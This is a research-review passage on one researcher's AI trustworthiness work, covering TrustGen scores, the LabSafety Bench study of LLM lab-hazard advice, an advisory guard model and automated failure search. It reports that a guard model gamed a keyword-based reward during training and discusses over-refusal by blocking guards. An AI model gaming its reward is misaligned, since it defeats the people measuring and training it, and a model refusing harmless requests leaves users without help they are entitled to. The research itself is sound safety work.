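The conclusion about open models still holds, but the best example changes. Llama 3.1 70B, which had seemed almost level with GPT-4o, drops well behind it, and Gemma 2 27B moves ahead. All these models are now old, so the scores reflect 2024 and are no guide to choosing a model today.

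An average can also hide differences that matter to a user. Among image generators, the open CogView-3-Plus had the highest average, 74.96, ahead of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 with 72.52. But DALL-E 3 scored 94 for safety, while CogView-3-Plus scored only 71. CogView-3-Plus led because it did much better on fairness and privacy, and the average weights all dimensions equally.

*TrustGen* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the version for the International Conference on Learning Representations, raised the number of models to 39. According to the Hoover Institution, 21 of them were language models. *TrustGen* again found that open models rivalled proprietary ones, and that the main remaining weaknesses were in fairness, privacy and resistance to making things up.

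The privacy results also complicate TrustLLM's finding that capable models are generally more trustworthy. Llama 3.1 70B scored 57.78 for privacy, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.82. TrustGen's privacy tests give credit only for refusals, although its safety score penalizes refusals of harmless requests as exaggerated safety. In one privacy question, a supposed novelist asks how a character could secretly collect students' private information. Llama 3.1 70B's low score shows that it answered many questions of this kind, not that it revealed anyone's data.

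## Safety of AI in laboratories and of AI agents

Bad advice in a laboratory can injure the person who asked for it within minutes. Zhang came to this problem through chemistry, where she was publishing before most of her work was on language models.

### From molecules to language models

Chemistry suited Zhang's work on graphs because a molecule can be drawn as a graph of atoms linked by bonds. In December 2021 Zhang announced a paper on retrosynthesis, planning how to make a molecule by working backwards from it. A chemist asks which simpler molecules could react to form the target, then asks the same about each of those, until every ingredient can be bought. *GNN-Retro* used a neural network designed for graphs to predict such routes. Two other papers from those years covered generating new molecules.

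Her group then tested general-purpose language models on the same material. Its benchmark for NeurIPS 2023 covered eight chemistry tasks and was led by her students Taicheng Guo and Kehan Guo, according to her University of Notre Dame page. A benchmark at NeurIPS the following year used "molecule puzzles", which required models to work out a molecule's structure from several kinds of evidence.

Both benchmarks test knowledge of chemistry, which differs from knowing how to do chemistry safely. The chemist Karen Wetterhahn died in 1997 after dimethylmercury seeped through her gloves. Wearing gloves is sound advice for most chemicals, but dimethylmercury passes quickly through latex. A model could describe the compound's structure correctly and still give the usual advice to wear gloves.

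### LabSafety Bench

*LabSafety Bench* tests whether language models recognise such dangers. Yujun Zhou, who had also led the work on measuring robustness without attacks, was the first author, and Zhang was the last and corresponding author. The team released the paper in October 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in January 2026.

The authors worry that researchers will trust a language model's advice because it is fluent. Some companies are already cautious. LabTwin, which makes a digital assistant for laboratories, uses language models to write reports and analyse data but keeps them away from direct experimental tasks. Individual researchers may be less careful. In a survey of Notre Dame graduate students who often did laboratory work, more than 10% said they regularly used language models to help design experiments. The survey covered only one university and did not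 measure whether students followed the advice without checking it.

The benchmark has two parts. The first has 765 multiple-choice questions, 632 with text only and 133 with an image. The second has 3,128 open-ended tasks based on 404 laboratory situations. In some tasks the model must identify hazards, and in others it must predict what would happen if someone took a particular action.

One situation in the paper involves a technician mixing chemicals that release toxic gases. A multiple-choice question about it might include "work in a fume hood" among the options, so the model would only have to recognise the right answer. In an open-ended task, the model has to identify the need for ventilation without that hint, along with every other danger the question does not mention. A researcher's request for help with a new procedure is like the open-ended task, because people rarely ask about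 a hazard they have not noticed.

The team tested 19 models. GPT-4o did best on the 632 text-only multiple-choice questions, answering 86.55% correctly, but no model exceeded 70% at identifying hazards in the open-ended tasks. Gaulin noted in *New AI Safety Benchmarking Reveals Major Risks in Experimental Decision-Making*, an article for the trade magazine *Lab Manager*, that several models scored below 50% on the improper use of equipment. Other weak areas included very cold materials, electricity and radiation.

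GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, initially led in identifying hazards, but its lead disappeared when the researchers fixed the length of the answers. Longer answers are more likely to mention items in the answer key, so the original ranking partly rewarded models for writing more. The score also doesn't account for the risk that a reader will overlook the one serious danger in a list of twenty.

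#### The human comparison

Fifty people also answered multiple-choice questions, without being allowed to consult references, and scored 65.52%, about 21 percentage points below GPT-4o. The comparison is reasonable as a test of memory, but people in a real laboratory can read a chemical's safety data sheet, look at the equipment or ask a colleague. The result therefore does not show whether a laboratory would be safer if it relied on GPT-4o. A better experiment would give two groups of researchers the same references, give one group a language model as well, and compare the hazards that each group missed.

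#### Attempts to improve the models

Further training on laboratory safety helped the smaller models. The researchers also tried retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt before the model answers. They used guidance from the World Health Organization and OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Most models they tested this way became less accurate.

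The researchers' explanation is that correct passages can draw a model's attention away from details in the question. For instance, a manual may rightly warn against pouring water into concentrated sulfuric acid, because the mixture can boil and spit. But someone with acid on their skin should rinse it off at once with plenty of water. If the search brings up the warning, a model might apply it to the injury.

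*Contextual Distraction* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, called this the paper's most striking result and warned against treating simple retrieval as a safety measure. It suggested having the model answer first, then retrieve the guidance and reconcile the two. This is sensible, but LabSafety Bench did not test it. The study's result applies to one standard retrieval method, and a more selective search might do better.

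#### How far the results still apply

The same blog post included a complaint that some of the models came from "a previous era". The team had chosen the models in late 2024. The journal received the paper in May 2025 and accepted it that November, so the published scores were for models more than a year old.

Later tests had mixed results. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that models could outdo PhD-level experts at troubleshooting. But OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, which asks models to find faults in biology procedures, while experts scored 54%. Both tests are about getting an experiment to work, but a procedure that works can still expose someone to a toxic gas.

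*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from a different team, is a closer successor. It tests whether AI systems that see and act in a laboratory notice hazards and refrain from unsafe actions. The systems showed a large gap between what they knew about safety in text and what they did.

#### Press coverage

*New Scientist* and *Science News* both covered the study in January 2026. TrustMeBro's *All major AI models risk encouraging dangerous science experiments* (2026), an automated rewrite of the *New Scientist* article, kept the original headline. The headline is broader than the evidence, since the 19 models in the study did not include those released in the year before publication. The rewrite reported that no model recognised every hazard and that some did little better than guessing. GPT-4o's score of 86.55% is consistent with both statements, because it is below 100%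 and the second statement is only about the weakest models.

Based on the study, Gaulin advised laboratory managers to have a person review any experiment planned with AI and to limit the use of AI in decisions that affect safety. She wrote the article with the help of generative AI, and it then went through an editorial review.

### Advice instead of refusal

LabSafety Bench measures a problem but does not fix it. One common remedy is a guard model, a second and usually smaller model that checks each request before the main model answers. If the guard model classifies the request as harmful, the user gets a standard refusal. This can produce the exaggerated safety that TrustLLM found in language models themselves, and it can override the developer's rules for how the main model should behave.

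Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, proposed letting the guard advise the main model without blocking it. Yue Huang was the first author and Zhang the last of nine, who also included researchers from IBM and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. The guard labels a request harmful or harmless and writes a short explanation. If it finds a problem, the software puts the advice in front of the request:

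new prompt = [risk label; explanation] + original request

The main model then answers the new prompt under its usual rules. In one of the paper's examples, the advice steered a creative request towards romantic writing without explicit content. In another, the advice classed a question about reproductive health as educational, and the main model answered it factually.

#### Training the guard

The researchers assembled more than 208,000 requests from over 55 public datasets, including HoneSet and TrustGen. The DeepSeek-R1 model wrote the explanations, GPT-4o-mini removed those that did not fit their labels, and people checked samples of the rest.

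They first trained their guard, GuardAdvisor, to imitate these examples. It became overcautious, recognising 97.78% of harmful requests but only 68.99% of harmless ones. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and learns from a score for each. Here a correct answer earned 1 and an incorrect one 0, and training used the difference from the group's average:

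advantage of an answer = its reward − average reward of the group

If one of four answers is correct, the average is 0.25. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25, so training makes the correct one more likely. When all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

An early version of the reward counted matching keywords, and the guard learned to exploit it. It could label a request harmful, explain why the request was harmless and still score well. The researchers replaced the keyword count with a language model that checked whether the label was correct and whether the explanation supported it.

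They also added harmless requests from datasets that the guard had not seen in the first stage and balanced the categories. The final version recognised 95.08% of harmless requests, but its accuracy on harmful ones fell to 85.95%. The following results are from a test set of 8,774 requests:

| Guard | Accuracy on harmless requests | Accuracy on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.08% | 96.09% |
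| Llama Guard 4 | 64.35% | 94.21% |
| WildGuard | 91.67% | 89.06% |
| Granite Guardian | 92.07% | 89.06% |
| GPT-4o as an advisor | 95.41% | 87.39% |
| GuardAdvisor | 95.08% | 85.95% |

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. At these rates, Llama Guard 3 would misjudge about 4 of the harmful requests and 4,249 of the harmless ones, while GuardAdvisor would misjudge about 14 of the harmful requests and 487 of the harmless ones. The two advisors had a harder task, because they also had to explain their decisions and identify harmless requests that raised concerns about honesty or typing errors.

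GuardAdvisor's balance looks better for most services. But false alarms do less harm in an advisory design, because a harmless request that the guard wrongly flags can still get a useful answer. An advisor can therefore be more cautious than a guard that blocks requests, yet the second stage of training made GuardAdvisor less cautious.

#### Whether the advice helps

Huang and colleagues tested whether the advice improved answers by comparing GPT-4o-mini's responses with and without it. On questions that tested honesty, responses written with GuardAdvisor's advice won 68.79% of comparisons and lost 28.03%. On text containing errors and other noise, they won 63.11% and lost 34.29%. Advice from GPT-4o, a stronger general-purpose model, made responses to noisy text worse. They won only 39.48% of comparisons, which suggests that a model needs specific training to give good advice.

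These comparisons cover harmless requests. For requests near the limits of what a model should answer, the main evidence is two examples, about romantic writing and reproductive health. They show how the method can avoid a needless refusal, but they do not measure how often a model still gives dangerous help after a warning. A guard that blocks requests can prevent such help even when the main model would answer them unsafely, whereas an advisor works only if the main model acts on its warnings.

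The honesty advice has the same weakness as HoneSet because it assumes the model has no tools. In one example, the guard warns that the main model cannot get live weather data for Paris. A developer whose model can search the web would need to give GuardAdvisor that information or remove this kind of advice.

The method adds only a small delay. With two main models, of seven and eight billion parameters, it increased the average response time by between 2% and 10% as the share of harmful requests rose from 0.1% to 10%. The researchers also proposed running the guard and the main model at the same time, and interrupting the main model only when the guard finds a problem.

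### Searching for failures

A guard can be trained only on failures that someone has thought of. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which Zhang's group presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) with Huang as first author, automatically searches for new failures. It generates questions, looks for those that a target model gets wrong and groups the errors by type. On all five datasets in the comparison, it found more errors in the target models than two earlier methods, AutoDetect and PAIR.

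A higher error rate here means that the search is better at finding difficult questions. It is not an estimate of how often a model fails in ordinary use. The grouping is more useful to developers, who can fix a type of failure more easily than thousands of separate mistakes. Zhang's thesis had clustered grid logs for a similar purpose. *ProbeLLM* also linked similar failures across successive versions of the GPT and Mistral models, which helps to show whether an update has removed a weakness.

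### Agents and general principles

Zhang's group has extended this work to agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, for example by searching files, running code or sending messages. An agent can cause damage without producing harmful text, so a guard that checks only the user's request may miss the problem. Huang led the group's paper on an agent guardrail trained on synthetic data, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. *Agent Training vs Induced Risks!*, at ICML the same year, is about risks that come from training agents. Another paper, for the speculative-ideas section of KDD 2026, discussed agents' "skills" and open questions about them.

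Zhang has also co-written two position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting an experiment. She was the last of eight authors on the first, a 2025 paper that called for an "adaptive interpretation" of the principles that AI systems should be helpful, honest and harmless. HonestLLM had already dealt with the conflict between honesty and helpfulness.

The second paper, from 2026, argued in its title that "general alignment has hit a ceiling" and that researchers should take "edge alignment" seriously. Alignment means making an AI system behave as people intend. Han Bao was the first of eight authors, Zhang the seventh and Yanfang Ye the last. Both papers are collective statements about how to design and train models, and their author lists don't show which arguments began with Zhang.
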